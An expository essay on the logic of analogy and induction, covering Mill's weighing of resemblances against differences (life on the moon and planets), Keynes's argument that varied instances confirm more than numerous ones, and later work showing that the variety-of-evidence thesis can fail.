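Reid held that an analogy was stronger the more alike the two things were. In his chapter on analogy in *A System of Logic*, Mill judges an analogy's strength by comparing the known resemblances first with the known differences, and then with the "unexplored region of unascertained properties". Many resemblances therefore give little support if there are just as many differences, or if nearly everything about the target case is still unknown.

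### Induction without the proof

Mill's argument from an elected board of directors to an elected parliament uses the older sense of analogy, a resemblance of relations. It succeeds only if the shared relation is the main cause of good or bad administration. A critic would look for another cause that matters as much. For instance, shareholders who dislike the board can sell their shares, but citizens who dislike parliament can't easily leave the country. If the threat of leaving is what keeps directors honest, the argument fails, however closely the two relations resemble each other. People then say that the speaker has failed to prove the analogy, which, as Mill noticed, implies that nobody could resist a proved analogy.

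In the more usual sense of "analogy", that proof is always missing, so Mill claims only that the target case is more likely to have the feature than it would be if it resembled nothing known to have that feature. He does not specify the initial probability. If the feature had a one-in-a-million chance, an analogy could make it ten times as likely and still leave it at one in 100,000.

Mill thought all reasoning went straight from one case to another. McRae (1974), in *Mill’s System of Logic*, calls this the most important thesis of the book. When people concluded that the Duke of Wellington, who was then alive, would die, their evidence was the deaths of John, Thomas and everyone else who had already died, not the rule that all men are mortal. Those deaths were also their evidence for the rule.

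If Mill is right, it matters less whether Aristotle's argument about Thebes uses a general rule as a step, since the rule and the prediction rest on the same evidence. The Athenian who fears a war with Thebes reasons in the same way as the man who expects Wellington to die, but he has far less evidence, since he is relying on one war that went badly rather than on every death in history.

### Which resemblances count

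Mill supposes that the projected feature depends on some property of the source case, but that we don't know which. We can rule out some properties, either because we have found cases that show they make no difference or because known laws imply that they couldn't. If the two cases share only properties we have ruled out, Mill says, the argument from analogy is "put out of court". Otherwise, each shared property we haven't ruled out makes the conclusion a little more probable.

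An invented example shows why ruling out irrelevant properties matters so much. Suppose the source case has ten properties, exactly one of which produces the projected feature, and each is equally likely to be that one. If the target case has six of the ten, the chance that it has the right one is 60%. If we then learn that four of the six shared properties have nothing to do with the feature, six candidates remain and the target case has only two of them, so the chance falls to 33%. If we had instead ruled out the four properties that the target case lacks, it would have all six remaining candidates. The conclusion would then be certain, and the analogy would have become a complete induction even though we had found no new resemblance.

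Mill thinks a resemblance counts even if nobody has connected it with the projected feature. His reason depends on a distinction between ultimate properties, which don't result from any other property of the thing, and derivative properties, which do. If two things share an ultimate property, they also share whatever follows from it, which may include the projected feature. If they share only a derivative property, that is some reason to think they share the ultimate property behind it, and so its other consequences too.

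Chemists reason like this about melting points. If two white powders melt at exactly the same temperature, they may well be the same compound, and if so, they will also dissolve in the same liquids. The chemist uses the melting point to infer which molecules the powders are made of, then predicts their solubility from the molecules.

The step back from effect to cause is the risky one, because different causes can produce the same effect. A shark and a dolphin have much the same shape because it suits fast swimming, not because they are closely related, so anyone who inferred from it that dolphins have gills would be wrong. Mill admits in the same chapter that different ultimate properties sometimes produce the same derivative one. In the chapter before, he points out that although night always follows day on earth, both result from the earth's turning in and out of the sunlight, and that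 there might be perpetual day on the surface of the sun. He could still say that things with similar effects have similar causes more often than things chosen at random do, which is enough to support his claim that resemblance raises the probability a little.

### Life on the moon

Mill's main example is whether the moon has inhabitants. He assumes that having inhabitants is a derivative property, which the earth has because of some of its other properties, though we don't know which. The moon is like the earth in being solid, opaque and nearly spherical. It seems to have, or to have had, active volcanoes. It gets about as much heat and light from the sun as the earth does, it turns on its axis, and its materials gravitate. Mill says that if we knew nothing else about the moon, these resemblances would make inhabitants more probable, though it would be useless to try to estimate by how much.

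But the moon is smaller than the earth, its surface is more uneven, and it looks volcanic all over. At least on the side facing us, it has no clouds and not enough air to bend light, and astronomers concluded from this that it has no water. Mill thinks these differences, considered merely as differences, might balance the resemblances, so that the analogy would give us no reason either to expect inhabitants or to rule them out.

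Mill then adds that animals on earth can't live without air and water. Any life on the moon must therefore depend on quite different conditions, which would come from the ways the moon differs from the earth. He concludes that all the resemblances now count against the moon being inhabited, so the more it is like the earth in other respects, the less reason we have to think it can support life.

Even in ordinary cases, a resemblance can count against an analogy. If two cars look identical but one has an empty petrol tank, that one can drive away only if something other than petrol moves it, such as a hidden electric motor. A mechanic who looks under the bonnet and finds the same engine, the same gearbox and no spare room has good reason to think the car won't move, because each likeness he finds leaves less space for a motor.

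But Mill goes too far in saying that this is true of all the resemblances. The car with the empty tank also has wheels like the other one, and an electric car needs them too. Similarly, creatures that could live without air and water might still need sunlight, so the moon's sunlight isn't evidence against them.

William Stebbing (not the logician Susan Stebbing, who defended Reid) gives a slightly different reason for the reversal in *Analysis of Mr. Mill's System of Logic*, an abridgement that Mill approved before publication. He says each resemblance shows that the moon and the earth have a similar nature. Presumably he means that if their natures are similar, life probably needs the same things on both. This version of the argument is better because it doesn't require us to guess what strange lunar creatures would live on. If the moon's rocks and chemistry are like ours, we can be more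 confident that life would need water there too.

On either version, the lists of resemblances and differences hardly affect the result. Mill thought they might cancel out, and he settled the question with one causal fact learned from animals on earth, that they need air and water. Even a hundred more resemblances of the same sort would not have made up for the lack of both.

Mill was right that the moon has no inhabitants, but some of his evidence was wrong. Most of the moon's craters were made by rocks from space, not by volcanoes. He was also wrong to infer from the lack of clouds that the moon has no water, since spacecraft have detected ice in craters near the poles where the sun never shines. But the moon has no lakes or rivers for anything to live in. Mill sensibly limited his conclusion to the near side, because nobody had seen the far side, which is just as airless, until a Soviet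 probe photographed it in 1959.

### Planets and unknown properties

Mill considers inhabitants more likely on some of the planets than on the moon. He says that these planets have an atmosphere and clouds, and therefore water or some similar fluid, and that there are strong signs of snow near their poles. Parts of them may be no hotter or colder than inhabited places on earth. They differ from the earth in average heat and light, speed of rotation, density and gravity, but Mill regards these differences as secondary. On the known properties alone, he finds a "decided preponderance" in favour of inhabitants.

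Mill nevertheless gives this result only "trifling weight", because the properties we know are so few compared with those we don't. He doesn't mention Reid here, but his reasoning also applies to Reid's argument about the planets.

Venus shows how much an unknown property can matter. Astronomers in Mill's day could see that it was covered in cloud, and water was the natural guess. The clouds are mostly droplets of sulphuric acid, and the ground beneath them is hot enough to melt lead. Mill wisely allowed for "some fluid analogous to" water, but astronomers could not have predicted the heat from what they could then see through a telescope.

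If we have observed the target case at length and it shares nine-tenths of its known properties with the source case, Mill puts the odds that it also has any particular derivative property of the source at nine to one, or 90%. His example is a newly discovered animal or plant that closely resembles a familiar one. A botanist can expect the new plant's unexamined properties to mostly agree with those of the familiar plant, and to differ about as often as the examined ones did.

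Mill doesn't say how to adjust this figure for ignorance, but a simple reconstruction shows why he needed to. Suppose we know ten properties and nine are shared. If only two more remain unknown, the shared proportion is at worst nine out of twelve (75%) and at best eleven out of twelve (92%), so 90% can't be far wrong. If 990 remain unknown, the proportion could be anything from 0.9% to 99.9%. Knowing that nine out of ten are shared then leaves the overall proportion almost entirely open, which seems to be Mill's position on the planets.

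Even when we know nearly everything, the rule is safe only for a property picked for no special reason. The poisonous death cap looks very like the paddy straw mushroom, which people eat all over south-east Asia, and pickers have died after mistaking one for the other. Someone who compared ten visible features might find that nine agreed. For most of the features he hadn't checked, such as how quickly the mushrooms rot, he could reasonably bet on agreement at nine to one. But whether a mushroom is poisonous depends on particular chemicals, and the one feature that differs may be a sign of them. Here that feature is the colour of the spores, which are white in the death cap and pink in the paddy straw mushroom.

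### When analogies conflict

Mill says that a target case's resemblances to the source can be weighed not only against its differences from the source, but also against a competing analogy. A new case may resemble some things that have the projected feature and others known to lack it. Amber is like vegetable products in some ways and like minerals in others. A painting of unknown origin may have some marks of one master and some of another. A vase may look partly Greek and partly Etruscan or Egyptian.

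A resemblance to a rival case weakens an argument more than an ordinary difference does. If a painting merely differs from Vermeer's other work, he may have been trying something new. If it also resembles the work of one of his contemporaries, somebody else could have painted it. Philo raised the same difficulty for Cleanthes when he compared the world with a plant. Mill weighs the two likenesses against each other, as he weighs resemblances against differences, to see which is greater. He gives no way of scoring them, and he assumes that nobody has found a conclusive mark on either side.

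In practice, people usually settle such questions by looking for a conclusive mark. Amber is hard and comes out of the ground, like stone, but some pieces contain insects. An insect could only have got there if the amber had once been soft and sticky, like tree resin. This one observation is stronger evidence than any number of likenesses in weight, colour or polish.

Paintings are harder to judge because a forger can create the resemblances on purpose. In 1937 Abraham Bredius, a leading authority on Dutch art, declared a newly found *Supper at Emmaus* a masterpiece by Vermeer. Han van Meegeren had painted it himself, using old canvas and the pigments that Vermeer used. A synthetic resin in the paint, of a kind first made in the twentieth century, proved the forgery. Van Meegeren had carefully matched the properties he expected experts to examine, so those matches did not show whether the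 other properties were also like Vermeer's.

### Adjacent cases

Mill concludes that an analogy has much value only when the target is what he calls an adjacent case, one whose circumstances differ little from those of the cases already observed. He introduced the word "adjacent" in the previous chapter, where it applies to time and place.

Mill's example is the sunrise. We expect the sun to rise tomorrow because we know what makes it rise, and for some five thousand years nothing has perceptibly interfered with the sun's light or the earth's rotation. Any cause strong enough to stop either one tomorrow would have had to go unnoticed all that time. But Mill thinks we can't be nearly as sure about a day twenty thousand years from now. By then a slow cause may have built up, or some large body may have reached us from far away.

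Our own calculation supports him. Suppose a certain kind of disaster strikes at random, on average once in five thousand years. The chance of one tomorrow is about one in 1.8 million, but the chance of at least one in the next twenty thousand years is about 98%. A record of five thousand years without a disaster would not be very surprising, since the chance of that is about 37%. So with such a record we can be practically certain about tomorrow and still know very little about the distant future.

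Knowing the causes usually lets us predict further ahead. Astronomers now expect the sun to keep shining for about five billion years, because they know what fuel it burns and roughly how much is left. But knowing the causes can also make us less confident. Mill imagines a bedridden man who lives within earshot of Niagara, has never seen it, and supposes the noise will last forever. If he knew the noise came from water pouring over a rock that was gradually wearing away, he would expect it to stop one day.

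Mill allows us to extend an observed regularity to a new place only if the same individual causes probably operate there. Being nearby is not enough, since a cause that exists here need not exist a mile away. All the known planets turned on their axes and, according to Laplace's theory, they had a common origin, so Mill thought that a newly discovered planet would probably turn too. Neptune, discovered in 1846, does turn, about once every sixteen hours. Planetary scientists still explain its rotation by the planets' common origin in a spinning disc of gas and dust.

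Adjacency in circumstances works in much the same way. We may have observed an effect many times, always with a large number of conditions present, without knowing which are necessary. Mill says the effect will very probably follow in a new case that lacks only one or two of those conditions.

A day is obviously closer than twenty thousand years, but we have no such scale for comparing circumstances. The moon lacks only a few of the earth's properties, but life can't do without those few. Engineers have also been misled by close resemblance. The first bridge over the Tacoma Narrows, in Washington State, was much like other large suspension bridges except that its deck was unusually narrow and shallow. In November 1940, four months after it opened, it twisted apart in a wind of about forty miles an hour. By a count of its features it was an adjacent case, but the deck was what should have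 kept it stiff. To tell whether a case is adjacent, we need some idea of which differences matter, and that is part of what we hoped to learn from the analogy.

### A guide-post

This is less of a problem if we treat the analogy as a reason to look further. Mill says that no competent scientist will be satisfied with an analogy, however probable its conclusion, when a complete induction is possible. He will use it as "a mere guide-post" to where he should investigate.

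Mill applied this to the theories of light, which rested on analogies with streams of particles and with waves. He accepted neither theory as established, because he thought nobody could ever test them properly, but he thought both were useful for suggesting experiments. He was too pessimistic about the tests. The particle theory of the time implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied that it travels more slowly. In 1850 the French physicist Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water, which refuted that particle theory. His experiment is a good example of the kind Mill said analogies could suggest.

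He also warned that scientists who mistake a hypothesis for an established truth will stop looking for alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a later case. Heated elements give off light of particular colours, and for many years some nineteenth-century physicists assumed that atoms produced these colours as tuning forks produce notes. They therefore searched for the patterns of frequencies that a vibrating fork would give. The comparison gave them something to look for, but it also kept them looking in the wrong place, and the true explanation came only with quantum theory.

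### Counting properties and choosing them

Critics of Mill's account complain that nobody can count properties. The ratio of shared properties to known ones depends on how we divide them up, as Mill's own remarks about the moon show. Taken roughly as he lists them, the moon resembles the earth in seven properties and differs in six, so it shares seven out of thirteen, or 54%. But he infers the lack of water from the lack of clouds and air, so perhaps these three differences should count as one, which makes seven out of eleven, or 64%. The moon has almost no air largely because it is too small to hold it, so this difference could be merged with the difference in size, which makes seven out of ten, or 70%. Volcanoes appear in both lists, once because the earth has them too and once because the moon seemed to have so many more.

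Mill could reply that we should count only ultimate properties, which would stop us counting the same thing several times. This is a good answer in principle, but we can't tell that the moon lacks air because it is small until we understand why small bodies lose their air. As we understand such causes better, we can count more accurately, but we also have less need to count, because we can ask directly whether the moon has what life requires.

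The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who present analogies are usually on one side of a dispute, so the properties they list are not a random selection. Someone who favours the conclusion will mention the resemblances, and his opponent will mention the differences. Mill's insistence on weighing both lists partly corrects this, since an honest reasoner has to write his opponent's list as well as his own. But even an honest astronomer in 1843 could list only what he could see through his telescope. He knew the shapes, movements and brightness of the planets but almost nothing about their chemistry, which matters far more to life.

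In 1956 the economist Roy Harrod gave a mathematical defence of this kind of argument. He treated the known properties of the source case as a random sample of all its properties, like balls drawn from an urn. If the target case shared only half of the source's properties, a random sample of ten would include nine or more shared ones only about 1% of the time. So if the target shares nine of the ten known properties, it very likely shares most of the unknown ones too.

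If Harrod were right, the number of unknown properties would hardly matter. Similarly, the accuracy of an opinion poll depends on how many people the pollster asks, and hardly at all on the country's population. If nine of ten randomly chosen properties were shared, the true proportion of shared properties would lie between about 55% and nearly 100%, at 95% confidence. If ninety of a hundred were shared, it would lie between 82% and 95%. Mill's low opinion of the argument about the planets would still make sense, but because we know so few of their properties rather than because of how many are unknown.

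However, nobody draws properties at random. Bredius examined the features that van Meegeren had prepared for him, and astronomers examined the ones that reach us as light. Harrod's calculation also assumes that the draws are independent. If one underlying cause produces all ten known properties, we have drawn one ball and looked at it ten times. If half the balls in the urn are of the shared kind, ten independent draws would all be of that kind about once in a thousand times, but a single draw would be half the time. Mill's worry about the unexplored region is therefore reasonable, because the explored part may not be typical of the rest.

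### Irrelevant and harmful resemblances

Mill's exclusion of irrelevant properties answers one well-known objection. Achinstein's comparison of swans with line segments shows that a rule which counts every resemblance in an argument's favour will support absurd conclusions. We know that the logical structure which "same colour" shares with "same length" has nothing to do with gathering in groups, so Mill would exclude it. No other listed resemblance would then connect swans with lines, and Mill would reject the argument.

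The exclusion helps much less when we don't know what is relevant. Suppose a new drug and an established painkiller are both white powders. If nobody had ever studied drugs, Mill would have to say that the shared colour made it slightly more probable that the new one relieves pain. A pharmacist would ignore the colour, because she knows of hundreds of white powders with different effects. The rule works well for her because of her wide experience of other drugs, and a beginner who followed the same rule would take the colour seriously. The exclusion doesn't solve the counting problem either. It removes some properties from the list but doesn't determine how to divide up the rest, or whether being opaque should count for as much as having sunlight.

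Some relevant resemblances also weaken an analogical argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from McKay (1993), who noted that microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica and that simple life might therefore exist on Mars. Mars today is as cold as Antarctica or colder, but 3.5 billion years ago it was probably warmer, so present-day Mars resembles Antarctica more closely than ancient Mars did. But cold makes life harder, and the Antarctic microbes survive in spite of it, so ancient Mars is more likely to have had life than present-day Mars.

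Mill's rule excludes properties that have no connection with the projected feature. Cold is connected with life, but it hinders it, and under the rule as he states it, the shared cold would count in favour of life on Mars today. He could fix the rule by asking whether each resemblance helps, hinders or has no effect on the projected feature. He did something close to this for the moon when he noticed that it had no air.

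## Why did Keynes value varied instances more than numerous ones?

Hume remarked in the *Enquiry* that nothing is so alike as eggs, yet nobody relies on one egg tasting like the others until he has eaten many. He then asked what reasoning could draw a conclusion from a hundred eggs that it wouldn't draw from one, if the hundred are no different from the one. Keynes replied in *A Treatise on Probability* that there is no such reasoning. If we knew that a hundred instances were exactly alike, they would support a conclusion no better than one of them. Further instances help only because they differ, or may differ, from the earlier ones.

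Keynes thought Hume should have tried eggs under varied conditions, for example in January and in June, and from a town and a village. He might then have learned that two eggs can look the same although one is good and the other bad. If they had all tasted good anyway, he would have learned that neither place nor season matters, which he could not have learned from any number of January eggs from one village.

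### Condition, conclusion and scope

For Keynes, a generalisation is a claim that everything that meets a condition, φ, also has a further feature, f, which is the conclusion. He writes it g(φ, f). In "All swans are white", φ is being a swan and f is being white. Each white swan we have seen is an instance, or source case. The next swan is the target case, and whiteness is the projected feature. Keynes puts a general rule between the source and the target, as Aristotle did in his argument about Thebes.

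Keynes deals here only with rules meant to hold without exception, so one black swan refutes the rule that all swans are white. He leaves claims such as "most swans are white" for a later part of the book.

A generalisation's probability before anyone has looked at an instance depends on its scope, meaning how much it requires in the condition and how much it claims in the conclusion. Hume expected his eggs to taste the same, but he didn't say that they would be equally nourishing. The claim that all eggs taste the same and nourish equally can't be more probable than the claim that they all taste the same, because it includes that claim. If the chance that they all taste the same is 80%, and the chance that they nourish equally given that they taste the same is 50%, the chance of both is 40%.

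Adding to the condition makes a generalisation safer. "All fresh hens' eggs taste good" is safer than "All eggs taste good" because it doesn't cover stale eggs or ducks' eggs. Keynes noted that we can't always rank two generalisations in this way. For example, we can't tell from their scope whether "All hens' eggs taste good" is more probable than "All ducks' eggs are nourishing", since neither follows from the other.

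### What the instances have in common

Suppose someone eats three fresh hens' eggs with brown shells, two boiled and one fried, and enjoys them all. The positive analogy is everything true of all the examined instances, which here includes being fresh, being a hen's egg, having a brown shell and tasting good. The negative analogy is everything true of some instances and false of others, such as being boiled.

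Keynes distinguishes the known analogy from the total analogy, which we would find if we knew everything about the instances. If the same hen laid all three eggs but the eater doesn't know it, their common origin is part of the total positive analogy but not of the known one. Keynes calls a resemblance among only some of the instances a sub-analogy. Sub-analogies are a worry when we don't know whether the other instances share the resemblance. If two of the eggs came from the same farm and nobody remembers where the third came from, all three may have come from there.

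The man concludes that all fresh hens' eggs taste good. This generalisation leaves out the brown shells, although all his eggs had them. The shell is therefore a superfluous resemblance, a feature that all the examined instances share but the generalisation ignores. Keynes writes φ₁ for all such features together. When we know everything about the instances, he writes the strength of the argument as

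g(φ, f) / A(φφ₁f).

The slash means "given", and A(φφ₁f) means that the examined instances all share φ, φ₁ and f. So the formula stands for the probability that everything with φ has f, given that evidence. But f may depend on φ₁ as well as φ. Perhaps the eggs tasted good because they were brown, or because hens that lay brown eggs get better food. Each resemblance we remove from φ₁ rules out one such possibility.

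If φ₁ were empty, we would have what Keynes calls a perfect analogy. We would know everything about the instances, all of those with φ would have f, and they would have nothing else in common. Further instances couldn't improve the argument, but Keynes saw that it would also be useless, because no new case could have everything that the old ones share. (One thing that is true of every egg on a plate is that it is one of the eggs on that plate.)

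A perfect analogy can therefore be useful only if we may ignore some resemblances. Keynes took the uniformity of nature to mean that we may ignore mere differences of time and place. Broad objected that no two things differ only in time and place, because a thing in another place also has different surroundings, which may matter. He also pointed out that all examined instances share the property of having been examined. No experiment can remove that resemblance, so anyone who generalises has to judge it irrelevant without being able to test this.

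### Twenty-one eggs

The table shows the effect of one varied instance. Every egg in it is a fresh hen's egg that tasted good. A rival generalisation adds a condition, for example that fresh hens' eggs taste good only if they are brown, or only if they are brown and boiled. Four shared features yield fifteen such conditions, taken singly or in combination.

| Egg | Bought in | Month | Shell | Cooking | Shared by all eggs so far | Rivals left |
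|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | village | January | brown | boiled | village, January, brown, boiled | 15 |
| 2nd to 20th | village | January | brown | boiled | village, January, brown, boiled | 15 |
| 21st | town | June | white | boiled | boiled | 1 |

The second through twentieth eggs rule out nothing. The twenty-first rules out fourteen rivals, because it lacks three of the suspected features and still tastes good. A single fried egg that tasted good would rule out the last one. Broad similarly said that one instance that differs from the others in many of these respects is worth more than dozens exactly like them.

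The count assumes that the same thing makes every egg taste good. Someone could still claim that eggs are good if they come from the village or if it is June. All twenty-one eggs fit this claim, and only an egg bought in town in some other month would test it. Such either-or explanations are endless, so a few varied eggs can't rule them all out. We usually ignore them because they seem unlikely from the start.

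If the twenty-first egg had tasted bad, the generalisation would have been false, but nobody could have said whether the cause was the town, the summer or the white shell. To find the cause, we need two cases that differ in only one respect, as Mill recommended. Changing everything at once is useful mainly for showing that many circumstances make no difference.

Another way to deal with a superfluous resemblance is to put it into the condition. After twenty eggs, the man could have limited his conclusion to the claim that fresh brown hens' eggs from the village taste good when boiled in January. This is much safer, but it doesn't help someone buying eggs in town in June.

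Keynes gives a real example of people who generalised from instances that had too much in common. When iron ploughshares first came into Poland, a run of bad harvests followed, so the farmers blamed the iron and went back to wood. Keynes defends them, since they reasoned as scientists do and their conclusion may have had some probability given what they knew. But their fields had all had the same weather. The farmers would have learned more from a few iron ploughs in a district with better weather than from hundreds of further fields in their own.

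### When to count

The table would be harder to draw up in real life, because we seldom know everything about our eggs. It has no column, for example, for what the hens ate. If they all ate the same food, the eggs share a superfluous resemblance that we haven't noticed and so can't deliberately vary. The best we can do is eat more eggs and hope that some came from hens with a different diet.

Keynes thought the number of instances matters only because each new one may differ from the others in some way we don't know about. The less we know about our instances, the more their number matters. In a well-controlled experiment, the scientist knows how her cases differ, so she hardly needs to count them. Keynes described pure induction, which relies on number alone, as a last resort in an advanced science but sometimes the first resort when people know very little.

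People sometimes attribute to the number of instances a confidence that comes from their variety. In Keynes's day, astronomers' predictions from Newton's theory, printed in the *Nautical Almanac*, came true many thousands of times a day. Keynes thought we are impressed by how widely the circumstances differ, rather than by the repetition. Newton's theory covers tides, comets and falling stones, and if it had succeeded just as often but only with the tides at a single port, we would have much less reason to trust it elsewhere.

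### Two kinds of difference

Differences among the instances strengthen a generalisation, unlike differences between the source and target of an analogy, which weaken the analogy. The two are easy to confuse because philosophers have called both "negative analogy". In the 1960s the British philosopher of science Mary Hesse used the phrase for the ways a model differs from what it represents, and many later writers have followed her. When physicists compare gas molecules to billiard balls, for example, the colour of the balls belongs to the negative analogy in Hesse's sense, since molecules aren't red or white.

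Keynes invited the confusion by first defining negative analogy for just two objects, as whatever measures the differences between them, and only then for larger sets. But both of his objects are instances we have already examined and know to have the projected feature. In Hesse's use, one of the objects is the target, and we don't yet know whether it has that feature.

Reid's argument about the planets shows how much variety matters. Mars is smaller and colder than the earth and has much thinner air. While we don't know whether Mars has life, these differences are reasons to doubt that it does. If we found life there that had arisen independently of life on earth, Mars would become a second instance of a planet with life. The same differences would then be good evidence that life doesn't need a large, warm planet with thick air, and life on other small, cold planets would seem more likely.

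The two kinds of difference are also connected, because a difference between source and target weakens an analogy most when it concerns a feature that all the source cases share. In Hume's example of circulation, people, frogs and fish have very different skins, so a new animal's strange skin gives us little reason to doubt that its blood circulates. But they all have hearts and trees do not, so they are a poor guide to circulation in trees. Mill weighs resemblances against differences, and his method would work better if he counted only the differences that his source cases had not already shown to be harmless.

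Varied instances are therefore most useful when we don't know what the target will be like. Keynes says that, in most scientific arguments, a prediction depends less on the number of past cases than on how closely their circumstances resemble those in which we expect the prediction to hold. Eggs bought in town in June are of little use to someone who wants to know only whether one more brown village egg will taste good in January, but someone who wants a rule for all eggs needs them.

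### How far repetition can take us

Keynes also worked out how much support repetition gives when we leave everything else aside. His result is a simple case of what people now call Bayes' theorem. Call the generalisation g, and let p₀ be its probability before we count the new instances. Since g says that there are no exceptions, all *n* instances are certain to turn out as it says if it is true. Let *q* be the probability that they would all turn out that way if g were false. There are then two ways in which we could come to see *n* good eggs:

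1. The generalisation is true, and the eggs are good because of it. This has probability p₀ × 1.
2. The generalisation is false, and the eggs are good anyway. This has probability (1 − p₀) × *q*.

After we have seen the eggs, the probability of the generalisation is the first of these as a share of the total:

pₙ = p₀ / (p₀ + *q*(1 − p₀)).

The result now depends on *q*, which we find by multiplying the probabilities of the separate instances, each one given that the earlier eggs were good and that the generalisation is false. Suppose p₀ is 0.1 and we try five eggs so varied that, if the generalisation were false, each would have only a 0.5 chance of being good, even after the earlier successes. Then *q* is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03, and five good eggs raise the probability of the generalisation from 10% to 78%.

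Suppose instead that the five eggs come from a box we have already started. The earlier eggs from it were good, so each of these is very likely to be good whether or not the generalisation is true. If each has a 0.99 probability of being good even when the generalisation is false, *q* is about 0.95, and the probability of the generalisation rises only to 10.5%.

| New eggs, all good | Varied eggs (0.5 each) | Near-duplicates (0.99 each) |
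|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 18% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 78% | 10.5% |
| 10 | 99% | 10.9% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 23% |
| 345 | almost 100% | 78% |

Five varied eggs provide as much support as 345 near-duplicates, and one provides as much as 69. If the probability of each new instance were exactly 1, *q* would stay at 1, and no number of instances would make any difference. This is Keynes's answer to Hume again, since we could have predicted with certainty any instance we knew to be identical to an earlier one.

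Keynes proved in this way that every new instance raises the probability of the generalisation, provided that we could not have been certain of it beforehand. He did so without assuming anything about causes or laws of nature. But a probability can go on rising forever without ever reaching 50%. To show that it approaches certainty, he needed two conditions:

- The generalisation must start with a probability above some fixed positive amount, which can be very small.
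- If the generalisation is false, the chance that the next instance goes against it must always stay above some fixed positive amount, however many have gone in its favour.

Near-duplicates often fail the second condition. Their probability stayed at 0.99 in the table, but in practice it would rise gradually towards 1. Suppose all our eggs come from one farm, and that if the generalisation is false there is a 50% chance that every egg from this farm is good. Then *q* can never fall below 0.5, and the probability of the generalisation can never rise above about 18%, however many of the farm's eggs we test. A few eggs from somewhere else might raise it further.

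Keynes's own example is the claim that the sun will rise every morning for the next million years. Another sunrise supports this claim only if there was some chance that the sun would not rise that day if the claim were false. That chance is tiny because the first failure could come on any of some 365 million mornings. If all of them were equally likely, another ten thousand sunrises would raise the probability of the claim only from 10% to about 10.0002%.

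The theorem also applies to mathematics, which doesn't involve causes. Pierre de Fermat wrongly thought that the formula 2^(2^a) + 1 always gives a prime number. It does when *a* is 1, 2, 3 or 4, but when *a* is 5 it gives 4,294,967,297, which is 641 times 6,700,417. Checking a number that large by hand is very laborious, and Keynes thought that the first four successes gave people some reason to believe the formula, or at least to examine it further.

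Keynes described this line of inquiry as a blind alley. If the starting probability, p₀, is zero, the formula gives zero however many instances we find, and we can't use it to work out p₀. The English logician W. S. Jevons had assumed that any hypothesis we know nothing about is as likely to be true as false, but Keynes thought this led to contradictions. He believed that in most ordinary cases the starting probability comes from analogy, which needs its own justification.

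### Does varied evidence always confirm more?

The variety-of-evidence thesis is the modern name for the idea that, other things being equal, more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, lists Keynes's book among the thesis's classical treatments. The thesis long seemed obviously true, and some philosophers claimed to have proved it. But in 2002 Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, described a simple model in which it sometimes fails.

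Their model adds a complication that Keynes ignored. He assumed that we know how each egg tasted, but scientists often have to rely on an instrument that may be faulty. In the model, a reliable instrument always gives the right answer, and an unreliable one gives positive reports at random, whatever the truth. We want a second positive report and can get it from the same instrument or a new one. A new one seems better, because reports from the same instrument share any fault it has, which is a superfluous resemblance.

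Suppose, for simplicity, that each instrument tests a hypothesis directly. The hypothesis has an initial probability of 10%, each instrument has a 30% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one gives a positive report 10% of the time. One positive report from each of two instruments raises the probability of the hypothesis to 76%, but two from the same instrument raise it to 83%. An unreliable instrument would give two positive reports only once in a hundred times, so the second report is good evidence that the instrument works, which also makes the first report more trustworthy. With two instruments, we have less evidence that either one works, because each has given only one report.

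In this model, two instruments do better than one exactly when the probability that an instrument is unreliable, multiplied by the probability that an unreliable instrument gives a negative report, is below one half. In the example, the product is 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.63, so one instrument does better. If an instrument is at least as likely to be reliable as not, two always do better.

In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (2013), François Claveau replied that unreliable instruments may be systematically biased instead of random. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos too high will do so every morning. If we change the example so that an unreliable instrument has a 10% chance of being one that always gives a positive report, a second report from the same instrument adds no evidence. Two positive reports from one instrument then raise the probability of the hypothesis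 only to 37%, while positive reports from two instruments still raise it to 76%.

Physicists encountered a bias of this kind in 2011, when the OPERA experiment in Italy seemed to show that neutrinos travel faster than light. The team had timed more than 15,000 neutrinos, and a second run with the same equipment gave the same result. The main cause was a badly connected cable in the timing system, which all the measurements had relied on. Other detectors in the same laboratory then found that neutrinos don't travel faster than light. Varying the instances, as Keynes advised, is the right way to expose a fault like this.

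We can vary the consequences of a hypothesis that we test, as well as the instruments we use, and in this case the thesis can fail even with biased sources. Claveau and Grenier give an example in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, restated here as a medical case. A patient has a 50% chance of having a certain disease. The disease produces an antibody in 33% of patients, and 1% of people without the disease also have the antibody. A second antibody is just as informative, and the two occur independently among people with the disease and among people without it. There is a 75% chance that the laboratory is reliable. If it is not, there is a 33% chance that it always reports a positive result, and otherwise it always reports a negative one.

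The laboratory reports that the patient has the first antibody, which raises the probability of disease to 79%. If the doctor asks it to test for the same antibody again, a second positive result leaves the probability at 79%. If she asks for the other antibody instead, the evidence is more varied, but a positive result lowers the probability to 67%. Only about one patient in nine has both antibodies, so positive results for both make it more likely that the laboratory reports everything as positive. The probability of that bias rises from 8% at the start to 39% after the first result and 67% after the second.

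Varied evidence can give weaker support even when the reports come from different laboratories. In another of their examples, two independent sources each have a 50% chance of being reliable. Two positive reports about the same consequence raise the probability of a hypothesis from 50% to 85%, while positive reports about two different consequences raise it only to 79%. When a consequence is rare but strong evidence for the hypothesis, it can be better to check it again than to test a different one.

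Claveau and Grenier also consider sources that are partly independent, such as two research teams that use the same type of machine. They find many more failures, including some in which a small increase in independence weakens the support for the hypothesis. When they increase the variety of the consequences in small steps, the thesis is wrong for more than a quarter of the combinations of values they consider. Nobody knows how often each combination occurs in practice, so the thesis may fail more or less often in real cases. They conclude that the thesis is an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

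Some of these failures may come from the way Claveau measured partial independence. Landes argues that the measure is inconsistent, and that the failures Claveau found in his 2013 model disappear under a simpler one. This doesn't remove every failure, since the two examples with antibodies and independent sources compare only complete independence with none. In *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, Osimani and Landes also found failures in a different model. In their model, even reliable sources make occasional errors, and unreliable ones are biased towards positive reports but don't always give them, as a study might be if its sponsor wanted a particular result.

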